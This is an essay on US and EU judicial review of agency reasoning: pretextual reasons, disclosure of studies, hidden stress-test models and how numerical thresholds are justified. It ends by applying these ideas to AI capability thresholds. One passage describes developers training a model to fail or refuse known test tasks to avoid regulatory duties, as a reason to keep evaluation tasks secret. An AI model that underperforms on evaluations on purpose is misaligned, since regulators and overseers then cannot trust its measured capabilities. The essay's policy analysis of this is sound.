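An agency can give its reasons on time without giving its real ones. *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019) concerned Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross's decision to ask about citizenship in the 2020 census. He said that the Justice Department had requested the data to help it enforce the Voting Rights Act. Documents from the litigation showed that he had wanted the question since shortly after taking office, and that his staff had gone from department to department looking for one that would request it.

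The Court accepted that a secretary could reasonably choose to include the question. It still rejected the decision, 5–4, because the stated reason was "contrived" and didn't explain what had happened. Justice Clarence Thomas objected in dissent that the majority had gone beyond the proper record to find a hidden motive.

This is how courts address the "charade" that Mathews complained of, but only to a limited extent. Judges presume that officials act properly, and they usually won't investigate motives without a strong showing of bad faith. Ross lost because his staff left an unusually full trail of evidence. Agencies do still lose this way. Chagnon, Flynn and colleagues (2026) report a November 2026 ruling that temporarily stopped the National Park Service from closing a golf course in Washington. The Service had terminated the operator's lease and then justified the closure by saying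 the course had no operator.

### Changes of policy and weak evidence

An agency usually doesn't need better reasons to change a policy than to adopt one. *State Farm* left some doubt about this, which *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2009), a case about isolated swear words, settled. The broadcasting regulator had to show that it knew it was changing its policy and had good reasons for the new one, but not that the new policy was better than the old. An agency must explain more if its new policy rests on facts that contradict its earlier findings, or if people have come to rely on the old policy.

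Agencies can also act on weak evidence if they are open about it. In *FCC v. Prometheus Radio Project* (2021), the same regulator had relaxed its limits on how many media outlets one company could own, predicting that this would probably not harm ownership by women and minorities. Its data were poor, and a lower court told it to do better. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, because the regulator had acknowledged the gaps, asked the public for better data and received little, and the law doesn't generally require an agency to commission its own studies. Wildermuth notes that the justices still spent several pages reviewing the regulator's data and its explanation of them.

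A regulator facing a new danger doesn't have to wait for certainty. But *State Farm* also held that an agency can't just recite the words "substantial uncertainty". It has to describe the evidence it has, explain how that evidence led to its decision, and normally say why it is acting before looking for more. It is also hard to overturn a rule by criticizing the agency's study. Chagnon and colleagues describe another November 2026 case, in which a federal appeals court upheld a rule on home-improvement loans because the challengers' criticisms didn't show that the agency's report was "fatally flawed".

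### The Supreme Court since 2024

The Court's recent decisions are not all consistent. *Ohio v. EPA* (2024) concerned an Environmental Protection Agency plan to limit air pollution that drifts across state lines from 23 states. Commenters asked whether the plan's limits would still make sense if some of those states dropped out, which litigation soon made likely. The agency added a clause to keep the plan in force for whichever states remained. The Court voted 5–4 to put the plan on hold because, in the majority's view, the agency had given the commenters "no reasoned response". *Summer 2026 Update* (Hickman, Pierce and Walker, 2026) also describes the dissent by Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who pointed out that the limits seemed to depend on nationwide industry data, not on the number of states, and that nobody had shown they would have been different with fewer states.

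The Court was more forgiving a year later in *FDA v. Wages & White Lion Investments* (2025). Makers of flavoured e-cigarettes said the Food and Drug Administration had misled them about the evidence they needed to sell their products. The agency had told them that no specific type of study was necessary, then rejected their applications, which contained neither a randomised trial nor a study following users over time. An internal memo from July 2021 had called the lack of such studies a "fatal flaw".

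The Court unanimously held that the FDA had not changed its position on the evidence, because the FDA had promised so little in its public guidance that the rejections didn't contradict it. The FDA said the memo had played no part in the decisions, and the justices wouldn't question that statement without a strong showing of bad faith. The result is slightly perverse, because an agency that publishes pages of vague advice has less to explain later than one that commits itself clearly.

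The test may matter more now. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (June 2026), the Court overruled the 1935 precedent that let Congress protect the heads of independent agencies from dismissal, though it has kept that protection for the Federal Reserve. If a new president can replace an agency's leaders at once, the agency will probably change course more often.

These tests don't help a challenger if Congress has barred judicial review. *Mullin v. Doe* (June 2026) concerned a programme that lets people from countries in crisis stay in the United States temporarily. The government had ended it for Haiti and Syria, and the challengers said that officials had skipped a required consultation about conditions there. The statute allows "no judicial review of any determination" about which countries qualify. The Congressional Research Service's *Mullin v. Doe* (2026) explains that the Court, by 6–3, read "determination"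 to include the steps leading up to the decision as well as the decision itself. Only constitutional claims might still be reviewable. The challengers warned that a secretary could now end protection on a coin flip, and the majority answered that Congress could stop such abuses, for example by controlling the budget. Justice Elena Kagan argued in dissent that judges could still check whether officials had followed the required steps.

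Eighteen days later, the government cited the decision in a dispute with a drug company. The Department of Health and Human Services' *Notice of Supplemental Authority* (2026) argues that the company can't get around a similar bar by challenging an intermediate step. After *Doe*, a statute can require officials to follow a procedure that nobody can enforce in court, unless the case raises a constitutional issue.

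Pierce thinks the Court could go further and overrule *State Farm*. The Administrative Procedure Act's "concise general statement" is a modest demand, and when Congress passed the Act, the Supreme Court's most recent decision on the meaning of "arbitrary" was the one about berry boxes. Kavanaugh wrote in 2008, as a lower-court judge, that some of the duties judges had added were inconsistent with the Act's text. Pierce hopes the Court will leave *State Farm* alone, because without it policy may swing from one extreme to the other with each new president. He also points out a large gap in the law. The Act doesn't apply to the President, so no statute requires reasoned decision-making when a president makes a rule directly by executive order. Agencies that carry out the order are usually still subject to the Act.

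### How European courts do it

The EU's courts also say that they won't substitute their judgment for that of the body that made the decision. On complex technical questions they look for a "manifest error of assessment", which is a lenient test, but they compensate by checking how carefully the institution worked.

The leading case is *Technische Universität München* (1991). A Munich university had imported a Japanese electron microscope and wanted an exemption from customs duty. Scientific instruments qualified only if no European company made an equivalent one. The European Commission consulted a group of experts, decided that a Dutch microscope was equivalent, and refused the exemption. The European Court of Justice held that procedural guarantees matter even more when an institution has discretion. The institution must examine "carefully and impartially" all the relevant aspects of the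 case, hear the person concerned, and give adequate reasons. The Commission had failed on all three. It relied on its expert group, but nothing showed that the members knew enough about the scientific uses of such microscopes. The university had no chance to explain its needs to the group, and the Commission did not adequately explain its refusal.

An American judge would probably have found the same faults, but might have started from the explanation and worked back to the evidence. The European duty applies directly to the investigation. An institution must have the right people examine the right facts, and can breach the duty even if it explains its decision well. Later cases made the test stricter. In *Pfizer Animal Health* (2002), the court upheld an EU ban on an antibiotic in animal feed, but said an institution may depart from its scientific committee's opinion only if it gives reasons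 of a comparable scientific level. In *Tetra Laval* (2005), a merger case, the Court of Justice said judges must check whether the evidence is accurate, reliable, consistent and complete enough to support the conclusion.

The two systems treat late and false reasons in similar ways. EU institutions must in principle give their reasons with the decision, and they normally can't make up for a missing explanation by giving one in court. The EU doctrine of "misuse of powers", which means using a power for a purpose other than the stated or permitted one, covers some of the same cases as the American rule on pretext. The systems differ more in who can sue. A company or campaign group often can't challenge a general EU rule directly, because it has to show that the rule affects it in a particular way. An American trade association can usually find a member with the right to sue.

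### How often agencies lose

Most rules never reach a court, and when agency decisions do, the agency usually wins. The law professor David Zaring found in *Reasonable Agencies* (2010) that courts upheld agencies a little more than two-thirds of the time, whichever standard of review they said they were applying. But under the first Trump administration, New York University's Institute for Policy Integrity found that agencies lost, or backed down after being sued, in more than three-quarters of the challenges it tracked. These figures cover only decisions that someone thought worth paying to challenge, so they don't show what share of all rules are badly explained.

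Judges' politics also affect the outcome. Richard Revesz's 1997 study of 250 decisions by the federal appeals court in Washington found that judges' votes depended on which party's president had appointed them, and even more on who else was on the panel. Miles and Sunstein's *The Real World of Arbitrariness Review* (2008) found the same pattern in decisions that applied the *State Farm* test. Republican appointees were significantly more likely to strike down liberal agency decisions than conservative ones, and Democratic appointees did the reverse. The gap widened when all the judges on a panel were appointees of the same party.

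Miles and Sunstein don't think politics dominates judges' votes, but they have "grave doubts" that hard-look review works as a neutral safeguard, and they suggest softening it. Strauss replies that political bias may appear in hard-look review without being caused by it. Judges had political views long before *State Farm*, and he thinks the case gives them a reasonable framework for reviewing what agencies do. He may be right that a looser test wouldn't remove the bias, since judges would still have to decide which explanations were bad enough to fail. But *State Farm*'s four grounds for rejecting a rule are broad, and a judge who dislikes a rule can often find an "important aspect" that the agency missed. The airbag ruling, on which all nine justices agreed, is probably a better model for a fair test than the disputed seatbelt ruling.

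### Whether review slows rule-making

If courts can strike down a rule for any gap in its reasoning, officials may spend years guarding against legal challenges. The legal scholar Thomas McGarity argued in 1992 that rule-making had "ossified". According to the Cato Institute's *Embracing Ossification*, he claimed that court review and other procedures had made rules so hard to issue that agencies were turning to other ways of setting policy. NHTSA was a common example. Mashaw and David Harfst had argued in 1987 that, after its defeats in court, the agency shifted from writing safety standards towards recalling defective cars, which was easier to defend but saved fewer lives.

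For years nobody tested the general claim across the government. Yackee and Yackee (2010), in *Administrative Procedures and Bureaucratic Performance*, did so with data on every active rule-writing agency from 1983 to 2006. They found that agencies issued many rules fairly quickly. Procedural constraints seemed to speed up some rules, though this effect faded or reversed for proposals that had been pending for a long time. Yackee and Yackee (2012), in *Testing the Ossification Thesis*, studied 1950–1990, which includes the years when hard-look review arrived, and found only weak and mixed evidence of a serious slowdown.

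Other studies also give the critics less support than they might expect. A review on Jotwell, a website where legal scholars discuss new research, describes a 1992 analysis of 150 environmental rules that found almost no link between White House review and how long a rule took, though this has little bearing on review by courts. Jordan's *Ossification Revisited* examined 71 cases in which judges had sent rules back, and concluded that this did not significantly stop agencies from getting what they wanted. He acknowledged that the prospect of review might deter agencies from attempting complicated rules.

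Pierce answered the Yackees in *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real*. He argued that they had no good standard for deciding when a rulemaking takes too long, and suggested using the deadlines that Congress sets, which agencies rarely meet. This is a fair challenge, but Congress sometimes sets deadlines that no agency could meet with the staff it has, so a missed deadline doesn't prove that judges caused the delay.

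Both sides may be right about different rules. An average over thousands of rules mostly reflects minor ones that nobody contests. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in 2012 that the workplace safety regulator had taken more than seven years on average to issue a significant standard, with a range from 15 months to 19 years. The office listed rigorous court review among the causes. None of these studies can count the rules that officials never proposed because they expected to lose in court. The evidence is therefore consistent with long delays to the few rules that are expensive, technical and likely to be challenged in court, but it doesn't support the claim that judges have brought rule-making to a halt.

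## Publishing the evidence and answering objections

A judge can find a gap in an argument just by reading it, as the Supreme Court did in *State Farm* when the car safety agency failed to consider requiring airbags. A wrong number is harder to catch because an explanation based on bad tests can still be logical. American courts therefore require agencies to publish the studies behind a rule early enough for critics to respond.

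### The cement tests

The requirement grew out of a dispute over a 1971 Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) rule that limited the dust from new cement kilns to 0.30 pounds per ton of raw material. The law allowed only limits that manufacturers could achieve with adequately demonstrated equipment, and the EPA cited tests on existing kilns to show that this limit was achievable.

Companies commenting on the proposal had seen only a brief summary of the results. The agency released the details in April 1972, four months after it had adopted the rule. One cement company gave them to Ralph Striker, an engineer who designed dust controls for cement plants. The agency had reported emissions of 0.202 pounds per ton from a kiln in Pennsylvania, comfortably within the limit. Striker called that figure "grossly erroneous" because of inaccurate sampling, and put the true one at about 0.404, which would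 exceed the limit.

The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, already had the case and sent it back so that the agency could consider Striker's analysis. The agency added the analysis to the record but didn't reply to it. In *Portland Cement Association v. William D. Ruckelshaus* (1973), Judge Harold Leventhal found a "critical defect" in how the agency had reached its decision. He wrote that an agency shouldn't base rules on data that is, to a critical degree, known only to the agency. He added that it should generally disclose the basis for a rule when it proposes the rule. If a legal deadline makes that impossible, it should release the information as it becomes available and consider comments even after issuing the rule.

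The court never decided whether Striker was right, and it couldn't have done so fairly without an answer from the agency. The rule survived disclosure. ELR's *Portland Cement Ass'n v. Train* (1975), which summarizes the later case, reports that the agency reconsidered the disputed points and the court upheld the standards.

### The blacked-out pages

An agency can also publish a study but leave out the parts that weaken its case. In 2004 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) adopted a rule to help companies send broadband over power lines. Power lines carrying broadband leak radio signals, which amateur radio operators feared would drown out their own. The FCC decided that the risk of interference was "small and manageable", relying partly on field tests by its own engineers.

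The operators' association asked for the tests before the rule came out and received one document. Two months after the rule, the FCC released five studies with parts blacked out. It said the missing parts were preliminary results or staff opinions, and that it hadn't relied on them. But it had left the headings on some of the pages, and one of them was "New Information Arguing for Caution on HF BPL". (BPL is broadband over power lines, and HF covers the frequencies that amateurs mostly use.)

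In *American Radio Relay League, Incorporated v. Federal Communications Commission* (2008), D.C. Circuit judges privately read the unredacted pages of the FCC's studies and found summaries of test data, scientific recommendations and conclusions about the studies' methods. They ruled that the FCC couldn't rely on a study while hiding parts that might count against it. The FCC had to release all five studies in full and take comments on them, but the court left the rule in place in the meantime.

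According to ARRL (2009), the association's own account, the FCC had done "literally nothing" about this almost a year later. It released the pages only after the association filed a new freedom-of-information request. At a test site in Allentown, Pennsylvania, staff had noted that emissions showed no noticeable decay 230 metres along the line from the device that fed in the signal. The FCC had deleted that note but left the graph beside it. In another study, an executive at a broadband company had argued that its system would have passed if the engineers had measured distance differently. FCC staff had called this argument "invalid", but the FCC deleted their verdict and kept the argument. The association chose which pages to quote, but deletions like these seem to have protected only the FCC's conclusion.

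A challenger also has to show that the missing material mattered, by having something useful to say about it. The radio operators could do this partly because the FCC had left the headings visible. They would have had a harder time if it had blacked those out too, so an agency gains a slight legal advantage by hiding more. The duty is also limited because, as Judge David Tatel pointed out, an agency can keep a staff study out of the record altogether by not relying on it. The court didn't have to decide what happens when an agency has a better reason for secrecy, such as national security, because the FCC hadn't claimed that publication would expose any other confidential information.

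### Whether the statute requires disclosure

Brett Kavanaugh, then a judge on the D.C. Circuit, agreed to order the release only because precedent bound him. The Administrative Procedure Act lets an agency give notice of a rule by publishing "a description of the subjects and issues involved". Kavanaugh wrote that one searches the text "in vain" for a duty to disclose other information. In *Vermont Yankee* (1978), five years after the cement case, the Supreme Court had told judges not to add to the Act's procedures. Kavanaugh thought the disclosure duty was such an addition, though it might make sense as policy in some cases.

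The majority replied that it was enforcing a procedure already in the Act. People have a right to comment, and they can't comment meaningfully on studies they haven't seen. Tatel added that the Act's section on judicial review requires courts to examine "the whole record", and that a study with parts missing doesn't meet that requirement.

Tatel's argument has a firmer basis in the statute's text, but it supports a narrower duty, because judges don't need the full studies until there is a lawsuit. Critics need them before the agency decides, and the duty to disclose them that early rests mostly on the purpose of the comment period. A Supreme Court that prefers to read statutes literally could well abolish the duty of early disclosure.

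Kavanaugh and the majority also disagreed about whether the FCC had justified its estimate of how quickly signals weaken with distance. The FCC assumed that a signal's strength falls a hundredfold when the distance from its source grows tenfold. Three British studies suggested that it falls only about tenfold, which would mean much more interference. The FCC dismissed the studies in one sentence, saying it had received no convincing new information. The majority told it to give a proper explanation. Kavanaugh thought it had said enough, because the evidence conflicted and the FCC had chosen to keep its existing figure for the time being. "A short explanation can be a reasoned explanation," he wrote. He complained that judges had turned rule-making into a "laborious, seemingly never-ending process".

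### Which comments an agency must answer

The argument over the British studies was about whether an agency has to answer its critics. The Act doesn't exactly require it to either. Notice & Comment's *Ohio v. EPA and the Future of APA Arbitrariness Review* explains that the duty developed mainly in the lower courts, and that the Supreme Court seemed to take it for granted in 2024.

The duty to reply covers only significant comments. In the cement case, Leventhal said a critic has to show why a mistake might have affected the result. Striker did this by calculating a figure above the limit. A company that only pointed out a sampling error would not have been entitled to a reply.

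It can be hard to tell which comments are significant. *Ohio v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2024) concerned the EPA's plan for pollution that drifts between states. The agency had looked for the "knee in the curve", the point beyond which spending more on pollution controls would bring little further improvement. By the time the Supreme Court ruled, 12 of the 23 states had dropped out, and those 12 accounted for over 70% of the emissions the agency had planned to address. The majority thought the knee might be at a different point for the remaining states. The EPA's clause about states dropping out showed that it knew about the problem, but Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote that "awareness is not itself an explanation".

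Justice Amy Coney Barrett reviewed the comments and found that the closest to raising the objection was a single sentence from the Air Stewardship Coalition. The group said the EPA would need "a new assessment and modeling" if it treated the states' own plans differently. Barrett read this as a complaint that the agency was acting in the wrong order. The EPA had read it the same way and had answered that its legal deadlines required it to start early. In April 2024 the agency published a full explanation of why the number of states made no difference to the limits, but this came too late for the Court to consider.

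Barrett's argument seems stronger. If she is right, the EPA lost because it hadn't answered an objection that nobody had clearly made. An agency can guard against that only by replying at length to everything, in case a judge later finds a hidden point in a comment. The duty to answer objections is still worth having, since without it the EPA could have ignored Striker's analysis. But it would be fairer if courts held critics to Leventhal's standard and made them explain why their point matters.

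### When a demand for openness keeps evidence out

Requiring an agency to disclose the evidence it uses is different from barring it from using evidence it can't disclose. The best-known example is the Six Cities study, which Harvard researchers published in 1993. They followed more than 8,000 adults in six American cities and found that people died sooner where the air contained more fine particles. The EPA relied on the study when it tightened its air standards. But the researchers had promised their subjects confidentiality and refused to publish the raw data, and critics in industry and Congress called this "secret science".

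The researchers did let an independent team reanalyse their data. The Health Effects Institute, which the EPA and the car industry fund jointly, organised the work, and in 2000 the team largely confirmed the original findings. Two years later, in *American Trucking Associations v. EPA*, the D.C. Circuit agreed with the agency that obtaining and publishing the data behind every study it used would be impractical and unnecessary. So the duty from the cement case covers the studies an agency relies on, but not necessarily all the raw data that outside scientists hold.

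In 2018 the EPA proposed to go much further and generally rely only on studies whose underlying data the public could check. The milder final rule, published in January 2021, required the agency to give more weight to "pivotal" studies if their data on doses and health effects were available for independent validation. Supporters reasonably argued that other scientists fail to reproduce many published findings, and that a rule costing billions shouldn't depend on a result nobody has checked. But medical data are usually private for reasons unrelated to the quality of the research. The rule would have led the agency to discount good studies of real patients, which would probably have weakened limits on pollution.

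The EPA issued the rule under a "housekeeping" law that lets departments manage their internal affairs, and put it into force immediately. Less than a month later, on 1 February 2021, Brian Morris, a federal judge in Montana, vacated it at the new administration's request. He had found that the rule went beyond internal affairs, but he didn't rule on whether the policy was a good idea.

President Trump returned to the subject in May 2025 with an executive order called *Restoring Gold Standard Science*. The order directs agencies to publish the data and models behind influential scientific information, with exceptions for national security, personal information and business secrets. It also makes it harder for agencies to withhold models under the freedom-of-information exemption that the FCC had claimed for its blacked-out pages. The White House science office issued guidance in June, and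 agencies such as the National Institutes of Health published implementation plans in August. Thousands of scientists signed an open letter against the order, largely because it lets political appointees judge whether an agency's scientists have broken the order's standards.

The order's exceptions make it more careful than the 2018 proposal. But an official could still use standards such as reproducibility selectively, because nobody can easily repeat a fifteen-year health study. A capability threshold would face the same problem, since a regulator that could use only publishable evidence might have to ignore its most alarming test results because they were too dangerous to publish.

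### The Federal Reserve's hidden models

Officials sometimes withhold evidence because publishing it would spoil a test. Every year the Federal Reserve uses its own models to estimate how much each large bank would lose in a hypothetical severe recession. The result helps determine how much capital the bank must hold to absorb losses. For years the Fed published the recession scenario and the banks' results, but only a general description of the models.

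The Fed had two main reasons for not fully disclosing its stress-test models. If a bank knew how the models worked, it could move money into assets whose risks the models underestimated, and pass the test without becoming safer. Banks might also copy the models instead of assessing risk for themselves, and then they would all make the same mistakes. Ben Bernanke, then the Fed's chairman, warned in 2013 of a "model monoculture".

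Secrecy also has drawbacks. In *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (2023), Yaron Leitner and Basil Williams analyzed the gaming argument mathematically and found that hiding the regulator's model deters gaming but can also deter useful investment. A bank may decide not to make a sound loan because it can't predict how the regulator will treat it. Whether secrecy is worthwhile depends on how the two effects compare, and in some conditions it isn't.

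The banks had a simpler complaint, which was that a secret model set their legal capital requirements and they had no chance to criticise it. In December 2024 the Fed announced that it would change the stress tests, and industry groups sued the same month. According to Hintze (2026), they complained that opaque models produced volatile results. Some officials had agreed for years, including Randal Quarles, the Fed's head of bank supervision from 2017 to 2021. In a statement quoted in FindKnowDo's *Fed Proposes Greater Transparency in Stress Testing Framework*, Michelle Bowman, who now has that job, said she was disappointed that the Fed had acted "only after a lawsuit became inevitable".

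In October 2025 the Federal Reserve published the equations, variables and assumptions of its supervisory stress test models. *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (Federal Reserve, 2025) asked for comments on them and on proposed changes for 2026. Under the proposal, the Fed would disclose its models and scenarios every year and take comments on any material change to the models before using it. According to a Federal Reserve memo (2025), the test would start from banks' positions at the end of September instead of December, to make time for comments on the scenarios.

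Then, in February 2026, the Federal Reserve (2026) voted to keep the banks' existing capital buffers until 2027, when it could calculate new ones with models that took the comments into account. One governor, Barr (2026), objected in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension and Final 2026 Stress Test* that the buffers were already out of date. He wrote that putting the models through public comment would cause the stress tests to stagnate, and he thought the freeze showed this happening.

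His view has a worrying precedent. Before the 2008 crisis, the regulator of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two giant American mortgage companies, had set out its stress-test model in a published regulation. Scott Frame, Kristopher Gerardi and Paul Willen found in *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing* (2015) that the regulator never updated the model while the rule was in force, and that the model badly underestimated losses when house prices fell. The downturn used in the test was also too mild, so publication wasn't the only problem and may not have been the main one. Still, officials can easily neglect a model that they can change only by amending a regulation.

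The Fed finalized the changes on 30 September 2026. It voted 6–1 to take comments every year and average each bank's results over two years (Campbell 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). The averaging will begin in 2028 so that it uses only models that have been through public comment, according to a Chinese news report (鲍, *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*). Barr voted against the changes, saying they would significantly weaken the tests. All the large banks passed in 2026, according to the same Chinese report, but they had also passed when the models were secret, so the 2026 results don't show whether anyone is gaming the published models.

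### Developers who know the test

Gaming a test is a problem only when the test measures something other than what the regulator cares about. A toy maker who designs a water bead to fit through a 5.0 mm hole has made a smaller bead, which is what the safety commission wanted. A bank that rearranges its assets to suit a model may be no safer than before. Tests of AI models can be gamed in the way the bank's model can, because they use a limited set of tasks to estimate a much wider ability.

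Developers usually train on test questions to raise their model's score, but a capability threshold gives them a reason to lower it, because a high score brings extra duties. A developer that had the exact tasks could train its model to fail or refuse them, and the model might still be able to break into networks that weren't in the test. This is probably easier than gaming a bank stress test, which requires buying and selling real assets. Regulators therefore have a strong case for keeping the tasks secret while they are still using them.

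The case for hiding the rest is much weaker. Suppose a regulator announces that its threshold is the ability to break into a well-defended network without human help, and explains why. If a developer responds by building a model that really can't do this, the rule has worked. The regulator could also disclose how many attempts a model gets and who checked the scoring without revealing the tasks. Publishing the pass mark would let developers aim just below it, but hiding it creates the problem that Leitner and Williams identified, which is that developers who have to guess might hold back safe models.

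Barr's objection may apply to AI even better than the gaming argument does. The Fed kept its old capital requirements for an extra year so that it could consider comments, and AI models can change a great deal in a year. If a regulator had to take comments before every change to its tests, it would often be testing models that developers had already replaced. Leventhal's decision suggests a compromise. When time is short, the regulator could change a test first and publish what it safely can soon afterwards, but it would then have to answer critics.

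## Justifying where a numerical line is drawn

A regulator can publish its threshold, answer its critics and still struggle to explain why it chose that number over one nearby. The water-bead limit is a simple example. Because an ear canal measures 5.9 mm and an airway 6 mm, the safety commission had good reason to set the limit below 5.9 mm. It also wanted a margin, but no study could show whether the limit should be 5.5, 5.0 or 4.8 mm, so the commission had to choose from the range the evidence left open. Two American disputes, over benzene and ozone, show how much of that choice an agency has to explain.

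### Benzene: from 10 parts per million to 1

Benzene is an industrial chemical that causes leukaemia. In 1978 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety regulator, cut the legal limit in workplace air from 10 parts per million (ppm) to 1. The main studies concerned workers who had breathed much more than 10 ppm, and OSHA had little direct evidence about lower levels. It relied instead on a general policy of setting the limit for a carcinogen as low as industry could manage, since nobody could show that any level was safe.

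The Supreme Court struck down OSHA's new benzene limit by 5–4 in *Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980). Justice John Paul Stevens objected in the lead opinion that OSHA's policy would justify the lowest feasible limit for any carcinogen, however small the danger. He wrote that OSHA first had to show that exposure at the existing limit more likely than not posed a "significant risk". A one-in-a-billion chance of dying from a drink of chlorinated water clearly wouldn't count, he wrote, but a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying from regularly breathing petrol fumes might. Stevens left OSHA to draw the line between these two risks, which differ by a factor of a million. He said he was not imposing a "mathematical straitjacket" and accepted that the choice would rest largely on policy. Justice Thurgood Marshall replied in dissent that the Court was asking for measurements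 science couldn't supply, and that workers would bear the risk in the meantime.

In 1987 OSHA adopted the 1 ppm limit again, this time estimating that a working life at 10 ppm would cause about 95 extra leukaemia deaths per 1,000 workers and that the limit would reduce this to about 10. The Court's demand had produced a much better explanation of the same limit, nine years after OSHA first set it. But health risk alone still didn't explain the choice of 1 ppm, because 10 deaths per 1,000 is ten times the risk that Stevens thought a reasonable person might call significant. OSHA stopped at 1 ppm because it doubted that industry could reliably go lower.

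### Ozone: why 0.08 and not 0.07

The Clean Air Act tells the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to set air standards "requisite to protect the public health" with "an adequate margin of safety". In 1997 the EPA considered new limits of 0.07, 0.08 and 0.09 ppm for ozone, the main ingredient of smog, and chose 0.08. It knew of no level at which ozone became harmless. It gave several reasons for not going lower: the effects below 0.08 were less certain and mostly temporary, none of its scientific advisers had backed a lower number, and 0.07 was close to the peaks that occur naturally in some places.

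In 1999 the D.C. Circuit voted 2–1 to send the EPA's ozone standard back to the agency. The majority pointed out that ozone's effects always get milder and less certain as the level falls, so the EPA could use the same argument to justify almost any level. It compared the agency to someone who is told to select "big guys" and announces that he will judge them by height and weight, but never names a cut-off. The majority thought that, as the EPA read the statute, Congress had unconstitutionally handed over its power without a principle to guide the agency.

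The Supreme Court reversed that ruling in *Whitman v. American Trucking Associations* (2001). Justice Antonin Scalia read "requisite" to mean neither stricter nor looser than necessary, and held that this was enough guidance. Congress didn't have to say how much harm is too much. The Court also held that the EPA may not consider the cost of compliance when it sets these standards.

That settled whether Congress could delegate the choice, but not whether the EPA had properly explained choosing 0.08. In 2002 the D.C. Circuit upheld the number, accepting that weaker evidence at lower levels was a rational reason to stop there, at least until better studies were available. After those studies appeared, the EPA lowered the limit to 0.070 in 2015. The original explanation couldn't show that the limit had to be exactly 0.08, but critics could learn from it what kind of evidence would change the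 number.

### The latitude courts allow

Judges rarely make an agency prove that its exact number is right. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote in 1928 that when a line must be drawn and logic doesn't determine where, judges should accept the legislature's choice unless it is "very wide of any reasonable mark". The D.C. Circuit asks whether an agency's number falls within a "zone of reasonableness".

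Courts give agencies the most latitude for predictions at the edge of science. *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1983) concerned the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's decision to license power plants on the assumption that permanently stored nuclear waste would release nothing harmful. Some of that waste stays radioactive for hundreds of thousands of years, so nobody could test the assumption. The Supreme Court upheld the decision and said that courts should be at their "most deferential" towards such predictions. It also noted that the commission had made cautious assumptions elsewhere, partly to offset this optimistic one.

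An agency that picks an arbitrary number may still have to follow a fair procedure. In *Hoctor v. US Department of Agriculture* (1996), the department's published rule required animal dealers to build suitably strong enclosures, and the department specified in an internal memo that this meant an eight-foot fence for lions and tigers. A dealer with a six-foot fence objected. Judge Richard Posner held that nobody could reason from "strong" to eight feet rather than seven and a half. The department was free to choose eight feet, but it had to propose the number openly and take comments because it hadn't derived it from the existing rule.

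### Vermeule's defence of arbitrary choices

Vermeule (2017), in *Rationally Arbitrary Decisions in Administrative Law*, offers a theory of this deference. He distinguishes first-order reasons, which support one option over the others, from second-order reasons, which support choosing something even if no argument favours any particular option. He argues that under deep uncertainty, where nobody can put a justified probability on the outcomes, an agency may have only second-order reasons, and that courts should accept these as enough.

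Vermeule's main example is the Secretary of the Interior's decision on whether the flat-tailed horned lizard was a threatened species. Researchers used to estimate the lizard's numbers by counting droppings, but everyone now agreed that this method was worthless, and its replacement had not yet produced reliable figures. The Secretary found that the lizards were surviving across most of their range, and a federal appeals court rejected the finding in 2009 for lack of evidence. Vermeule objects that the opposite finding would have had no better support, so the court could have struck down either one. Under the test he proposes for judges, an agency has probably run out of reasons for choosing between two opposite decisions if a court could overturn either on exactly the same ground.

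He also denies that uncertainty obliges an agency to assume the worst. Decision theory allows a weighted mix of the worst case and the best case, and doesn't determine the weights. In some cases he would even let an agency flip a coin, because that at least isn't biased. Gersen and Vermeule later extended the argument in *Thin Rationality Review* (2016) to agencies that are merely short of time, information or resources.

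Vermeule is right that a court shouldn't demand evidence that nobody can get. But the lizard case is a weaker example than he suggests, because the Secretary claimed that the lizards were persisting, rather than saying "we don't know, and we have decided not to list it". A court can reasonably reject a guess that an official presents as a finding, and invite him to defend it as a guess. Vermeule comes close to this when he suggests that judges ask agencies to state clearly that they have to decide without knowing. He adds that an agency that has to return to the same court would hesitate to make that statement falsely.

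An agency might also claim uncertainty to hide favouritism. Vermeule answers that officials can lie about any decision, and that courts have the usual ways to catch them, such as requiring a formal record, making the agency answer comments, and checking whether its findings fit its conclusions. This answer is fair for decisions about lizards, but much less reassuring for an AI threshold that rests on secret tests, because outsiders can't use most of those methods.

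Richard Murphy, reviewing the article on Jotwell, asks, without answering, whether admitting the truth might do some harm if agencies and courts have long pretended to have a reason for every part of a decision. One possible benefit of the pretence is that officials who must give a reason keep looking for one and sometimes find it, as OSHA did with benzene. But officials can keep looking while admitting what they don't yet know.

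### Pricing the two kinds of mistake

Even when the evidence is thin, an agency can usually go beyond saying that it had to choose some number and explain which mistake it would rather make.

Suppose a regulator has to decide whether to restrict an AI model. Let *p* be the probability that the model is dangerous, *F* the cost of restricting a model that turns out to be safe, and *M* the cost of missing a dangerous one. Restricting is a mistake only if the model is safe, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*) × *F*. Leaving the model alone has an expected cost of *p* × *M*. Restricting is the better choice when

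*p* × *M* > (1 − *p*) × *F*, which rearranges to *p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

If a missed danger is 99 times as bad as a needless restriction, the cut-off is 1/100, or 1%. If it is 19 times as bad, the cut-off is 1/20, or 5%. Two regulators could therefore see the same test results, agree that a model has a 3% chance of being dangerous, and still reach different decisions. The regulator who considers a missed danger 99 times as bad would restrict the model, and the one who considers it 19 times as bad would not.

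Choosing a ratio of 99 over one of 19 is a value judgment about how many needless restrictions are worth accepting to avoid one disaster, and no test of the model can settle it. A legislature, a developer, or a hospital that fears being hacked can debate the ratio without seeing the tests. Publishing it reveals little. If the regulator announces a ratio of 99 to 1 and then restricts a model, an attacker learns only that the regulator put the risk of disaster above 1%.

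The formula also clarifies the benzene dispute. Requiring OSHA to show that a danger is more likely than not sets the cut-off at 50%, which makes sense only if *F* and *M* are equal. Marshall could have said that a needless expense for oil companies and a worker's leukaemia are not equally bad. (Stevens did let OSHA use cautious assumptions in estimating the risk, which softens the requirement.)

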